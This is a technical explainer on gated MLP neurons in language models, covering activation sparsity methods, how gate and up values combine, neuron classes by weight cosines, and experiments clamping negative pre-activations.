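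Szatkowski and colleagues also asked whether effective rank, the number of independent patterns in a table of activations, could predict how much masking a model tolerates without running the masking experiment. They computed effective rank for Gemma and Llama models on WinoGrande and divided it by the number of entries in each vector. This share fell as models grew, which is consistent with the rise in critical sparsity. But effective rank can't explain why critical sparsity differs between gate values and neuron activations, since the two have similar effective ranks.

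Effective rank shouldn't be expected to closely match how many activations can be dropped, because it depends only on singular values, which don't change when the activations are rotated. Rotating a vector with one nonzero entry can spread its length over every coordinate, so that none can be dropped without loss. Two tables of activations can therefore have the same effective rank even if one is very sparse and the other has no small entries. Effective rank also doesn't reflect how the later matrices use the values.

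### Selecting neurons by gate, up value or both

The best mask uses the neuron activation, but computing every activation takes two thirds of the block's computation. To avoid this, engineers have to predict which neurons will matter, and their comparisons of different signals show how much information each one carries.

In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first measured the ideal case, ranking neurons by exact activation magnitude and dropping the smallest 70% at every token. Perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tried. They note that the activations are sharply peaked and close to a Laplace distribution, in which the largest 30% of entries hold about 88% of the squared norm. This shape isn't evidence of specialised neurons, because a Laplace distribution has a kurtosis of 6, below the random baseline of 9.

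Their method, Prox, has two stages. The first approximates the ideal ranking. It estimates each neuron's gate and up values from the largest entries of the input and 4-bit copies of the two weight matrices, then ranks the neurons by the product of the two estimates. The second stage computes the selected neurons exactly, with the original weights. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the neurons selected by the estimated and exact rankings overlapped by 82% on average, compared with less than a third for random selections of the same size. The estimates are too rough to replace the activations. When Liu and colleagues skipped the second stage and used the estimated values, Qwen3-8B's average score fell by 24 points at the highest sparsity they tested.

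They compared Prox with CATS, which selects neurons by gate value, and COUNTDOWN, which selects them by up value. They matched the three methods on computation saved. A method that computes one of the three matrices in full has to drop 60% of the neurons to save 40% of the work. The table shows the approximate share of neurons dropped, calculated from their settings, and the average scores across their ten models, which come from the Qwen, Ministral, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. The six tests include mathematics problems and general knowledge.

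| Selection signal | Neurons dropped | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 71.6 |
| gate value (CATS) | 60% | 59.2 |
| up value (COUNTDOWN) | 60% | 68.6 |
| estimated product (Prox) | 62% | 71.1 |
| gate value (CATS) | 75% | 46.4 |
| up value (COUNTDOWN) | 75% | 64.8 |
| estimated product (Prox) | 70% | 69.9 |

With about 60% of neurons dropped, selecting by up value scores 9 points higher on average than selecting by gate value, and selecting by an estimate of both adds another 2.5 points. Selecting by up value did better than selecting by gate value in all ten models, by margins ranging from 0.7 points in Gemma 3 12B to 24.5 in Qwen3 4B. The rows at 70% and 75% are less comparable because Prox drops fewer neurons there.

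*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* introduced a fourth method, TEAL, which masks small entries in the input to every matrix, so it doesn't test one signal against another. TEAL was close to Prox at low sparsity but about 8 points behind at the highest setting. Reported gains in text generation speed range from about 15% for CATS to nearly 100% for Prox.

All these rankings leave out the length of the output vector. Including it, as the CETT rule does, might improve the selection further.

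### Training can reverse the ranking

In *SGA-Sparse*, Yin and Li (2026) compared selecting neurons by their gate values with selecting them by their up values. They first kept a fixed number of neurons at each token in frozen models, then trained whole models with the selection in place for about 30 billion tokens. During training, the neurons selected at each token receive the usual gradient and the dropped ones receive none, but a neuron dropped at one token can be selected at another. The table gives average accuracy on eight reasoning tests, where guessing would score about 35%.

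| Neurons dropped | Signal | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 54.9% | 62.6% | 67.7% |
| 50%, frozen | gate | 50.0% | 55.7% | 64.5% |
| 50%, frozen | up | 52.2% | 60.5% | 65.5% |
| 85%, frozen | gate | 37.5% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| 85%, frozen | up | 41.3% | 47.3% | 50.3% |
| 85%, trained | gate | 54.1% | 61.2% | 65.0% |
| 85%, trained | up | 54.2% | 59.8% | 63.9% |

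In the frozen models, selecting by the up value again works better than selecting by the gate value, with accuracy 9.8 points higher in the 3-billion-parameter model at 85% sparsity. Accuracy understates the difference because it is already close to chance with the gate value. Perplexity, which has no such floor, was 26 with the up value and 5,122 with the gate value.

After training, the gate value is better by 1.4 points in the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.1 in the 8-billion one, but the two signals are level in the 1-billion model. The gate value also led by 1.3 points in Qwen3.5 4B after 10 billion tokens of training. So the reversal is real but small, and it doesn't appear at every size. Most of these figures come from a single training run. Yin and Li did four shorter runs for the 3-billion model, in which the gate value led by 1.5 points at 85% and the two signals were level at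 75%.

They suggest that SiLU suits selection because it has a lower limit, whereas an up value used for selection has to both rank the neurons and carry the size of their contributions. They did not test this explanation. The experiment does show that the gate's weakness as a selector comes from the trained weights. The same architecture can learn to select neurons with the gate, but the usual training objective does not particularly encourage it.

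How much sparsity appeared to harm the trained models also depended heavily on the test. At 85% sparsity they lost 0.8 to 2.7 points of accuracy, but their perplexity on encyclopedia text was 24% to 31% higher than the original models'. Raising sparsity from 75% to 85% in the 3-billion-parameter model lowered its average on the reasoning tests by only 0.3 points, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 40.5 to 38.1.

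The sparse models were trained on 30 billion more tokens than the original models, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. The 1-billion model's score on ARC-Easy rose from 60.4% to 67.5% despite the missing neurons. A dense version that Yin and Li trained further while reducing its weights to three bits reached 65.5%, so much of the rise probably came from the extra training. A comparison with a dense model trained on the same tokens at full precision would give a better estimate of how much sparsity lowers the score.

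### Sparsity built in from the start

In *Spark Transformer*, You, Wu and colleagues (2025) built the selection into a model before training it. They used the design and training recipe of Gemma 2 2B, including its 2 trillion tokens of text, but changed the attention and MLP blocks. Each MLP block has 13,824 neurons, of which about 1,106, or 8%, are active at a token. Its three matrices have the same total number of weights as those in the original 9,216-neuron block, because the gate vectors are applied to only the first 1,024 of the input's 2,304 entries and the up vectors to only the rest.

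Sorting 13,824 values at every token would be slow, so the model estimates a cutoff instead. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the gate pre-activations and sets the cutoff about 1.41 standard deviations above the mean, which would leave 8% of a Gaussian distribution above it. It then subtracts the cutoff from every pre-activation and sets negative results to zero before applying GELU. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, a pre-activation of 2 becomes 0.59 before GELU, and a pre-activation of 1.2 becomes zero. GELU maps zero to zero and positive inputs to positive outputs, so the gate values include exact zeros and are never negative.

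The method relies on the pre-activations being roughly Gaussian. Random initial weights guarantee this, and You and colleagues found that it still held approximately after training. The share of active neurons stayed close to 8% in all 26 layers throughout training. The finished model nearly matched Gemma 2 on standard tests, even though each token could also attend to at most 256 others.

You et al. compared alternatives in training runs a sixth of the full length. Replacing GELU with ReLU, or keeping only the top 8% of pre-activations in the ordinary gated block, raised training loss considerably more. Squared ReLU didn't save enough computation. The researchers were surprised that dividing the input improved quality as well as saving computation, and they offer no explanation.

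In this model, a neuron with a closed gate contributes nothing, whatever its up value. But the designers chose the 8% setting, so it doesn't show how many neurons a text requires, and the nearly flat profile across layers doesn't show which layers contribute more. An analyst also has to account for the selection step when recording gate values. Applying GELU to the output of the gate matrix, which gives the correct values in Gemma 2, would make most of the closed gates look open here. Gemma 3n is worth checking for a similar step, because Szatkowski and colleagues describe this released model family as having sparsity-aware layers, citing Spark Transformer.

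## Reading the gate together with the up value

In a model with smooth gates, a neuron with a closed gate can write more to the residual stream than a neuron with an open one. Suppose two SiLU neurons have these values at the same token:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| gate pre-activation | 3 | −1 |
| gate value | 2.86 | −0.27 |
| up value | 0.02 | −6 |
| neuron activation | 0.06 | 1.61 |

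If their output vectors have the same length, neuron B contributes about 28 times as much as neuron A, yet a count of positive gates would record A as active and B as inactive. Neuron A's open gate means only that it would pass on a large up value if it had one.

### Four sign combinations

The gate pre-activation and the up value can each be positive or negative, which gives four combinations:

| Gate pre-activation | Up value | Effect on the residual stream | Largest possible activation (SiLU) |
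|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | adds the output vector | no fixed limit |
| positive | negative | subtracts the output vector | no fixed limit |
| negative | positive | subtracts the output vector | 0.28 times the up value |
| negative | negative | adds the output vector | 0.28 times the up value |

With a GELU gate, the factor in the last two rows is 0.17. With a ReLU gate it is zero, so only the first two rows matter.

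A positive activation can mean that the input matches both the gate and up vectors or that it opposes both, as with neuron B, so the activation's sign doesn't identify the signs of the gate and up values.

Closed gates also rarely produce a neuron's largest activations. If a neuron's gate pre-activation and up value are both 3, doubling them raises its activation from 8.6 to 35.9. Doubling both of neuron B's values raises its activation only from 1.6 to 2.9, because the gate value shrinks slightly in magnitude as the pre-activation falls from −1 to −2. A list of a neuron's strongest activations will therefore tend to leave out those that occur when its gate is closed.

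Whether we say "adds" or "subtracts" depends on the sign convention chosen for the up and output vectors. The gate vector's sign is fixed, because SiLU acts differently on positive and negative inputs.

### The "again" neuron

The closed gate matters in neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B-0424. The neuron's vectors can sensibly be compared with vocabulary items because it is in the last of the model's 32 layers, so its output goes straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix.

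Two published descriptions of the neuron differ in sign, but they agree if the up and output vectors were both negated between them. In 2025, Gerstner and Schütze described the output vector as pointing away from "again", with 5.12 as the neuron's largest positive activation and −3.48 as its largest negative one. In their 2026 description of GLUScope, the output vector points towards "again", and the extremes are 3.48 and −5.12. The convention of negating both vectors would produce this change, because the gate and up vectors had a negative cosine, −0.72, in 2025.

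The rest of this section uses the 2026 signs, which give a gate–up cosine of 0.72, a gate–output cosine of −0.72 and an up–output cosine of −0.85. The output vector points towards "again", and the gate and up vectors both point roughly the opposite way, which Gerstner and Schütze call "minus again".

With the gate and up vectors so similar, one would expect the gate pre-activation and the up value to have the same sign most of the time. If the inputs pointed evenly in all directions, they would agree on about 75% of tokens. On GLUScope's 20 million tokens they agreed on less than a third:

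| Gate | Up value | Share of tokens | Neuron writes | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | against "again", down to −5.12 | next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | negative | 17.3% | towards "again", up to 1.58 | "again" is the next token or a plausible one, as after "once" |
| positive | positive | 15.0% with the row below | towards "again", up to 3.48 | no obvious pattern |
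| negative | positive | 15.0% with the row above | against "again" | no obvious pattern |

The cosine failed as a predictor because it describes how the two dot products vary together but not their averages. The vectors entering the last layer evidently share a component that tends to make this neuron's gate pre-activation positive and its up value negative.

The examples about "again" occur where both values are negative. A negative up value means that the stream already leans towards "again", and the gate pre-activation is slightly negative for the same reason. The product of the two negative numbers is positive, so the neuron pushes "again" further up. An activation of 1.58 with a closed gate requires an up value of about −5.7 or lower, so at that token the neuron is in much the same state as neuron B. Someone who looked only at the neuron's largest positive and negative activations would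 see "door" followed by "often" at one end and adverbs at the other, and would miss "again".

Gerstner and Schütze also suggest that when the gate is open and the up value is negative, the neuron may suppress "again" so that the model predicts a similar word, such as "meanwhile", instead. When both values are positive, they suggest that the residual stream may have drifted towards "minus again" for unrelated reasons, since the model has more concepts than dimensions, and that the neuron corrects the drift.

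These are guesses from a handful of examples. The neuron writes against "again" on two thirds of all tokens, and it may only be lowering the score of a word that is seldom the right continuation. That would be useful in a model without bias terms. The "again" interpretation is also uncertain because it comes from the few strongest examples of the both-negative combination. That combination covers about 3.5 million of the sampled tokens, far more than could plausibly precede "again", and what the neuron does on the rest is unknown.

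Other neurons also carry information below zero. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons that separate similar inputs by giving them very different negative pre-activations.

### Six classes from three cosines

An analyst can learn something about every neuron without running the model, by comparing the neuron's three vectors. Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons by whether the output vector resembles the up vector, the gate vector, both or neither.

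Suppose the up and output vectors are the same vector u, with length 1. The neuron then adds

f(g · x) (u · x) u

to the residual stream. The quantity u · x is how much of the direction u the normalised stream already contains, so the neuron changes that amount in proportion to itself. With a positive gate value, it pushes the stream further along u if the stream already leans that way, and further from u if the stream leans away. Gerstner and Schütze call this enrichment. If the output vector is −u, the neuron pushes the stream back towards zero along u, which they call depletion.

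The gate vector may point along the same line or set a separate condition. Gerstner and Schütze use a cutoff of 0.5 for their six classes. They ignore the sign of the gate–output cosine because negating both the up and output vectors flips it. The shares in the table come from their counts for the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B-0424.

| Class | Up–output cosine | Gate–output cosine, without sign | Share of neurons |
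|---|---|---|---|
| enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.24% |
| conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

In a conditional enrichment neuron, for example, the up and output vectors might stand for the word "review" and the gate vector for "a verb comes next". When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens the stream's existing signal for or against "review". In a proportional change neuron, the gate and output vectors would stand for "review" and the up vector for "a verb comes next". When the stream already favours "review", the neuron adds to that signal if a verb is likely and subtracts from it if not. An orthogonal output neuron writes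 a direction that does not closely match its gate or up vector.

Some neurons fit their class only loosely. For example, a neuron counts as enrichment even if its gate and up vectors are perpendicular, as long as the output vector lies halfway between them, since its cosine with each is then 0.71. Gerstner and Schütze label such cases "atypical", and the shares above include them.

The 0.5 cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, as Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge. Neuron 28.4737, their example of enrichment, has a gate–output cosine of 0.505. Neuron 29.10900, their example of conditional depletion, has a cosine of −0.499, so a slightly lower cutoff would have made it a depletion neuron.

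"Orthogonal" is a loose description too. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the length of OLMo-7B's, typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. A neuron with a cosine of 0.3 still counts as orthogonal, though that is far larger. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted every neuron by its cosines, they found no cluster at zero. Many of the neurons classed as orthogonal belonged to clusters with a clearly positive or negative up–output cosine.

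The classes describe how a neuron behaves when its gate is open. A negative gate value flips the sign of the product of the gate and up values, so an enrichment neuron acts as a depletion neuron and vice versa. For example, neuron 31.9634 is a depletion neuron by its weights, but it strengthens "again" when its gate value is slightly negative.

### How the classes change with depth

Across the twelve models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the median up–output cosine is positive in the earlier layers and negative in the last layers. They count a neuron as manipulating its input if it belongs to any class except orthogonal output. Among these neurons, conditional enrichment is the most common class in the early-middle layers of every model. Fewer neurons manipulate their input in the last layers, and those that do are often depletion or proportional change neurons. Some models, including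 the OLMo ones, also have many conditional depletion neurons in the later-middle layers. The first layer differs widely between models.

In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons manipulate their input, rising to half in layers 7 to 11 of 28 (counting from 0). More than 80% of them are conditional enrichment neurons. The up–output cosines of these neurons rarely come close to 1, so they usually write something related to what they read instead of just amplifying it. In layer 4 of OLMo-7B, for example, one neuron activates on "Ireland", and words connected with Ireland are among the closest matches for all three of its vectors.

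Gerstner and Schütze propose that enrichment neurons help the model add related facts to a concept early on, and that depletion neurons later remove what the next-token prediction doesn't need. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on weights and selected examples. Their six main case studies are all from the last few layers, where they expected interpretable neurons, so these cases provide little evidence about earlier layers. They planned ablation experiments to test the idea.

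The order also differs from that in older, ungated models. In GPT-2, the neurons that write against their input are mostly in earlier layers, and OPT's token detectors, which lower the score of the token just read, are in the first half of the network. Gerstner and Schütze take this as an indication that gated models have quite a different internal structure. But part of the difference could come from classifying gated neurons without considering the sign of the gate value.

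### When the gate is usually closed

Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation in OLMo-7B-0424 between a neuron's up–output cosine and the share of tokens on which its gate pre-activation is positive. They don't give the coefficient, but their published code computes it for any layer. The correlation means that the neurons that look most like enrichment neurons tend to have open gates less often. If the gate of a conditional enrichment neuron is open on 10% of tokens, the neuron weakly depletes its direction on the other 90%.

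Oh and colleagues give a more precise way to describe this in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026). Instead of the raw weights, they use the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the activation most. For a gated neuron, leaving out normalisation, this direction is

f(g · x) u + f′(g · x) (u · x) g,

where f′ is the slope of f. The first term has the sign of the gate value. For neuron B it is −0.27u, and the second term is −0.43g, so at that token the neuron responds to movement away from both of its input vectors. Oh and colleagues average these directions over a sample of text and compare the average with the output vector. A gate that is usually closed can have a negative average value, in which case the result may contradict the weight-based class.

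In the largest ungated GELU models that Oh and colleagues trained (405 million parameters), 83.2% of neurons write against the direction they respond to, compared with half before training. They also measured OLMo-1B, a gated model that was among the twelve models Gerstner and Schütze had included. In each block, they picked the sixteen neurons whose output is most strongly tied to their input. On average, these neurons oppose their input in every part of the network except the last block, where they amplify it. The model's weight-based profile is nearly the reverse, with positive cosines earlier and negative ones at the end.

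Both results can be right, since sixteen exceptional neurons per block need not behave like the median neuron. Gates that are mostly closed could also explain the disagreement in the earlier layers, by turning enrichment into depletion. This explanation is less obvious for the last block, because the correlation in OLMo-7B suggests more open gates among neurons with negative cosines.

The sign of a gate's average value depends on the size of its values as well as how often it is open. A gate that averages −0.2 on 90% of tokens and 2.5 on the other 10% is closed most of the time but has an overall mean of +0.07. Comparing each neuron's weight-based class with its average gate value would show how often the class has the wrong sign.

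### Double checking

A gated neuron's two input vectors can both detect the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. In their two-dimensional example, the gate vector is (1, 0), the up vector is (0, 1) and the concept is (1, 1). The gate and up vectors are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the concept. The table compares this neuron with one whose gate and up vectors are both (1, 0).

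| Input | Perpendicular vectors | Identical vectors |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| (2, −2) | −3.52 | 3.52 |
| (−2, 2) | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| (−2, −2) | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The neuron with identical vectors can't distinguish (2, 2) from (2, −2). The neuron with perpendicular vectors has a large positive activation only in the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive, instead of in half the plane. Gerstner and Schütze say it activates positively only in that quarter. This is exactly true for a ReLU gate, but a SiLU gate also gives a small positive activation when both coordinates are negative.

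A neuron's vectors can be nearly perpendicular and still stand for closely related words, as in neuron 29.4180 of OLMo-7B. Its gate and up vectors have a cosine of −0.03, yet "here" is one of the closest words to each of them. Its output vector is closest to "there", although by its cosines it is an orthogonal output neuron. The neuron's strongest activation, 14.41, comes after the words "here or".

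Gerstner and Schütze argue that so many neurons have nearly perpendicular gate and up vectors because double checking is useful. But random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the pattern needs no special explanation. Any two perpendicular vectors also have a direction halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 to each, so evidence for double checking has to show that this direction corresponds to something in the text.

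### One input direction for each sign

The halfway direction also drives a neuron's strongest activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses this to describe a gated neuron as two simpler units, then compares them with the units of transcoders (separately trained networks that imitate an MLP block).

Write a for the gate pre-activation g · x and b for the up value u · x. When a is large and positive, SiLU returns it almost unchanged (for an input of 4 it gives 3.93), so the activation is close to ab. The product can be rewritten as a difference of squares:

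ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

Since a + b equals (g + u) · x and a − b equals (g − u) · x, this becomes

ab = ( [(g + u) · x]² − [(g − u) · x]² ) / 4.

A large positive activation therefore requires an input with a large component along g + u and a small one along g − u. For a large negative activation, it is the other way round. The table gives three examples:

| Gate pre-activation | Up value | Component along g + u | Component along g − u | Approximate activation |
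|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 | 8 | −16 |

The first two inputs have the same component along g + u, but the second gives less than half the activation of the first because its gate and up values are unequal.

Shabalin and Piotrowski accordingly treat each neuron as two features. One responds to g + u and adds the output vector, and the other responds to g − u and subtracts it. (They write the second direction as u − g, which lies on the same line.)

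Like a raw activation, the simple sum g + u changes when scale shifts between a neuron's up and output vectors. Scaling the gate and up vectors to length 1 before adding them avoids this problem. The sum of the scaled vectors also gives the exact direction that maximises ab for an input of fixed length, which is a natural condition because normalisation keeps the input's length nearly constant.

The lengths of the gate and up vectors also determine whether g + u and g − u are perpendicular. The dot product of these two directions is |g|² − |u|², so they are perpendicular when g and u have equal lengths, as they do when both are scaled to length 1, whatever the angle between them. Shabalin and Piotrowski say the two directions are nearly perpendicular because the gate and up vectors are, but if g and u are perpendicular and one is twice as long as the other, the cosine between g + u and g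 − u has a magnitude of 0.6.

The angle between the gate and up vectors also determines how large positive values of ab can be relative to negative ones. If the cosine of the angle is c, the largest positive and negative values for inputs of a given length are in the ratio (1 + c) to (1 − c). For neuron 31.9634, where c is 0.72, the weights allow a positive activation about six times as large as the largest negative one, but its actual extremes were 3.48 and −5.12. Its inputs in real text must therefore lean heavily towards g − u, which one cannot tell from the weights alone.

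The approximation fails once the gate closes. For neuron B, a × b is 6, but the activation is only 1.6. The input's component along g + u is −7, so the activation is positive even though the input points opposite to the direction that supposedly drives positive activations. The same happens in the "again" examples of neuron 31.9634. Splitting that neuron's examples by the sign of the activation alone would put the "again" examples in the same group as "door" and "volcanoes", at the weaker end.

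Shabalin and Piotrowski restrict their claim to strong activations. In their tests, neurons were easier to interpret when strongly activated than over their full range. Based on informal checks, though, they believe weak activations can be just as interpretable. Neuron 31.9634 is an example.

### Reading one neuron

The following procedure combines the weights with recorded activations. Hugging Face hosts GLUScope records for OLMo-7B-0424 and Gemma-2-2B, so the analyst can skip the recording for those two models.

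1. **Fix the signs.** If the gate and up vectors have a negative dot product, negate the up and output vectors. State the convention along with any result.
2. **Compute the three cosines.** This takes less than a minute for all the neurons of a model on one GPU. Report the numbers as well as the class, and compare them with the cosines obtained by pairing each up vector with another neuron's output vector.
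3. **Find the closest words to each vector, in both directions.** Include the sum and difference of the gate and up vectors, scaled to length 1. The unembedding matrix is the natural choice in late layers. For some early neurons, Gerstner and Schütze found that the input embeddings gave clearer results.
4. **Count the four sign combinations.** For each one, multiply its share of tokens by its average activation to see how much it writes in total. Suppose a neuron has a closed gate on 80% of tokens, with an average activation of 0.05, and an open gate on 5%, with an average of 1.2. If it writes almost nothing on the remaining tokens, the closed gate accounts for 40% of what it writes. A two-dimensional histogram of gate pre-activations and up values gives a fuller picture, including whether the values form separate clusters.
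5. **Read examples from each combination separately.** Include ordinary activations as well as the strongest, chosen at random from that combination. For neuron 31.9634, this would show whether "again" has anything to do with most of the 17.3%.
6. **Test the description on new text.** If the neuron supposedly strengthens "again" when both values are negative, collect new passages in which "again" is a likely next word and others in which it is not, and compare the activations. This checks for false alarms and missed cases, neither of which a list of top examples can reveal.
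7. **Ablate the neuron in each combination.** Replace its activation only at tokens with the chosen pair of signs, and measure the change in the score of the words in question. Ablating it everywhere would mix the cases in which neuron 31.9634 raises "again" with those in which it lowers it, and the two effects could largely cancel in the average.

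## Testing whether negative gate values matter

Many analyses count a neuron as off whenever its gate pre-activation is negative. This is correct for a ReLU gate, but with SiLU or GELU, the gate values of two neurons counted as off can differ considerably. A pre-activation of −0.5 gives a SiLU value of about −0.19, and a pre-activation of −4 gives about −0.07. If the up values and output vectors are equal, the neuron at −0.5 writes 2.6 times as much as the neuron at −4 with SiLU, and over 1,000 times as much with GELU.

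Neuron 31.9634 seems to raise the score of "again" while its gate is closed, which suggests that models can use slightly negative gate values. But one neuron is weak evidence, and a model might perform just as well if all these values became zero. Testing this requires changing the values and measuring the effect.

### Where analysts use the rule

Research on multilingual models relies heavily on counting activations above zero. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced a score for LLaMA-2 and BLOOM, neither of which uses ReLU. For each neuron, it takes the share of each language's tokens on which the activation exceeds zero, scales the shares to sum to 1, and computes their entropy. Low entropy means the neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) uses the same rule for Llama 3, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script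 Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) still uses it.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports the share of gate values that were positive in each layer, over 50,000 Wikipedia tokens in each of seven languages. The share ranged from 16% to 48% across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and from 18% to 46% across those of SmolLM3-3B-Base. The rule that only positive gates are on therefore counts more than half the gate values in every layer as off.

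For neuron activations, the share of positive values was within 0.2 percentage points of 50% in every layer of both models. The paper concludes that the sign of these activations gives no information about layers or languages. The average alone is weak evidence, because the sign of a neuron's activation depends on an arbitrary convention. If training favours neither sign, the average over 14,336 neurons will be close to 50% even if many individual neurons are far from it. Another of the paper's comparisons is more convincing. When the researchers selected neurons by their activations instead of their gate values, the methods that count values above zero lost 74% to 94% of their selectivity for particular languages.

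### Wasserstein neurons

Kong and colleagues tested directly whether models use negative pre-activations. They focused on a small group of neurons, the Wasserstein neurons. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* (2025), Sawmya, Kong and colleagues had identified these neurons by the unusual distribution of their values.

To score a neuron, Kong and colleagues ran encyclopedia text through the model and collected the neuron's pre-activations. They shifted and scaled these values to have mean 0 and variance 1, then computed the Wasserstein distance from a standard Gaussian. The simplest form of this distance is the average gap between the sorted values and an equally large sorted sample from the Gaussian, paired in order. A perfectly Gaussian neuron scores 0, while one whose scaled values are half −1 and half +1 scores about 0.54.

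The scaling removes the mean, so the score doesn't depend on how often the gate is closed. Another reason Kong and colleagues looked at negative values is that, in the high-scoring neurons of GELU and SiLU models, the departure from a bell shape is mostly below zero. It is less concentrated below zero in OPT, which uses ReLU.

A neuron's mapping difficulty measures how far apart it puts similar inputs. The calculation samples random pairs of tokens and finds the distance between each pair's input vectors and the difference between their pre-activations. It divides the input distances by the largest one in the sample and the pre-activation differences by their median. The mapping difficulty is the average ratio of scaled pre-activation difference to scaled input distance.

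Suppose the largest input distance is 50 and the median output difference is 0.8. Two inputs 10 apart have a scaled distance of 0.2. If their pre-activations are −0.3 and −2.7, the scaled difference is 3, and the ratio is 15.

The two scores select mostly the same neurons. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% lists from the two scores share 80% to 91% of their neurons. Ranking by skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, agrees less with the Wasserstein ranking, with an overlap of 39% to 69%.

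Mapping difficulty describes values before the nonlinearity, and the nonlinearity can erase much of the difference between them. SiLU turns −0.3 and −2.7 into −0.13 and −0.17, which differ by only 0.04. GELU turns them into −0.11 and −0.01. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the difference reaches the rest of the block.

### Clamping the negative values

The intervention sets a neuron's pre-activation to zero whenever it is negative and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Kong and colleagues applied it to the neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance in each layer. Selecting the top 1% affects about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Since SiLU(0) is 0, the gates of the affected neurons output 0 for negative pre-activations, as a ReLU would.

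The experiment had two controls. The first clamped the same number of neurons as the main intervention, chosen at random in ten separate draws. The second clamped the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distance, adding more until perplexity on encyclopedia text matched that of the main intervention.

Perplexity doubled in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B when they clamped the top 2% of neurons, and in Qwen3 8B when they clamped the top 5%. Random neurons had a much smaller effect. To match the damage from the top 1%, Kong and colleagues had to clamp about 50% of the lowest-scoring neurons in Mistral, 35% in Llama and 20% in Qwen. (They also give 40% for Llama, the figure they used in the benchmark tests.)

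They then tested grammar on two collections of sentence pairs, BLiMP and TSE. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one, such as "the keys to the cabinet are here" and "the keys to the cabinet is here". The model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs covering a broad range of English grammar. TSE has about 350,000 pairs but covers only subject–verb agreement, reflexives such as "themselves", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context.

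The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column averages eight tests of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

| Model | Neurons clamped | BLiMP | TSE | Eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 81.2 | 84.4 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | highest 1% | 77.5 | 55.2 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | lowest 40% | 81.5 | 85.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 83.3 | 84.6 | 73.2 |
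| Mistral 7B | highest 1% | 77.9 | 54.6 | 72.3 |
| Mistral 7B | lowest 50% | 82.8 | 87.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | none | 82.5 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | highest 1% | 80.6 | 78.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | lowest 20% | 81.3 | 82.4 | 73.2 |

Clamping a random 1% changed none of these scores by more than 0.3 points.

Kong and colleagues describe a double dissociation, in which each intervention harms an ability that the other largely spares. The pattern is clearest in Mistral. Clamping its highest-scoring neurons lowered its score by 30 points on TSE and 1 point on the other tests, while clamping the lowest-scoring half raised its TSE score and lowered its score on the other tests by 8 points. Llama shows a similar pattern, but Qwen does not. Clamping Qwen's highest-scoring neurons also did slightly more harm than the control on the non-grammar tests, although the gap was wider on TSE.

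In Llama and Mistral, TSE accuracy fell almost to chance, but accuracy on BLiMP, a broader test of grammar, fell by only 3.7 and 5.4 points respectively. The damage seems to be concentrated in particular constructions.

Breaking down Llama's errors by part of speech helps explain how two interventions with the same perplexity can have such different effects. Compared with the matched control, clamping the highest-scoring neurons made determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles harder to predict, but not nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs.

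### Early layers and training

Kong and colleagues divided Llama's 32 layers into eight groups of four and clamped the top 1% of neurons in one group at a time. Clamping the early groups had the largest effect. Clamping only the first four layers raised the error rate on words such as "ever" by about 20 percentage points. On BLiMP, early clamping most harmed subject–verb agreement and ellipsis (leaving out words that the listener can supply). Errors increased as they clamped more groups, starting from the first layer.

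Early layers may well do much of this grammatical processing, but a change there also passes through every later layer, so it has more chances to grow. Clamping other neurons in the same four layers, chosen to have a matching effect on perplexity, would help separate these two explanations.

The researchers followed the neurons through training in Pythia, a family of ungated GELU models with public checkpoints. They picked the neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance at the end of training and examined the same neurons at earlier checkpoints. The distance rose sharply over the first 25,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens. In Pythia 1.4B, clamping the top 5% of neurons harmed grammar more at checkpoints where those neurons had a higher average distance.

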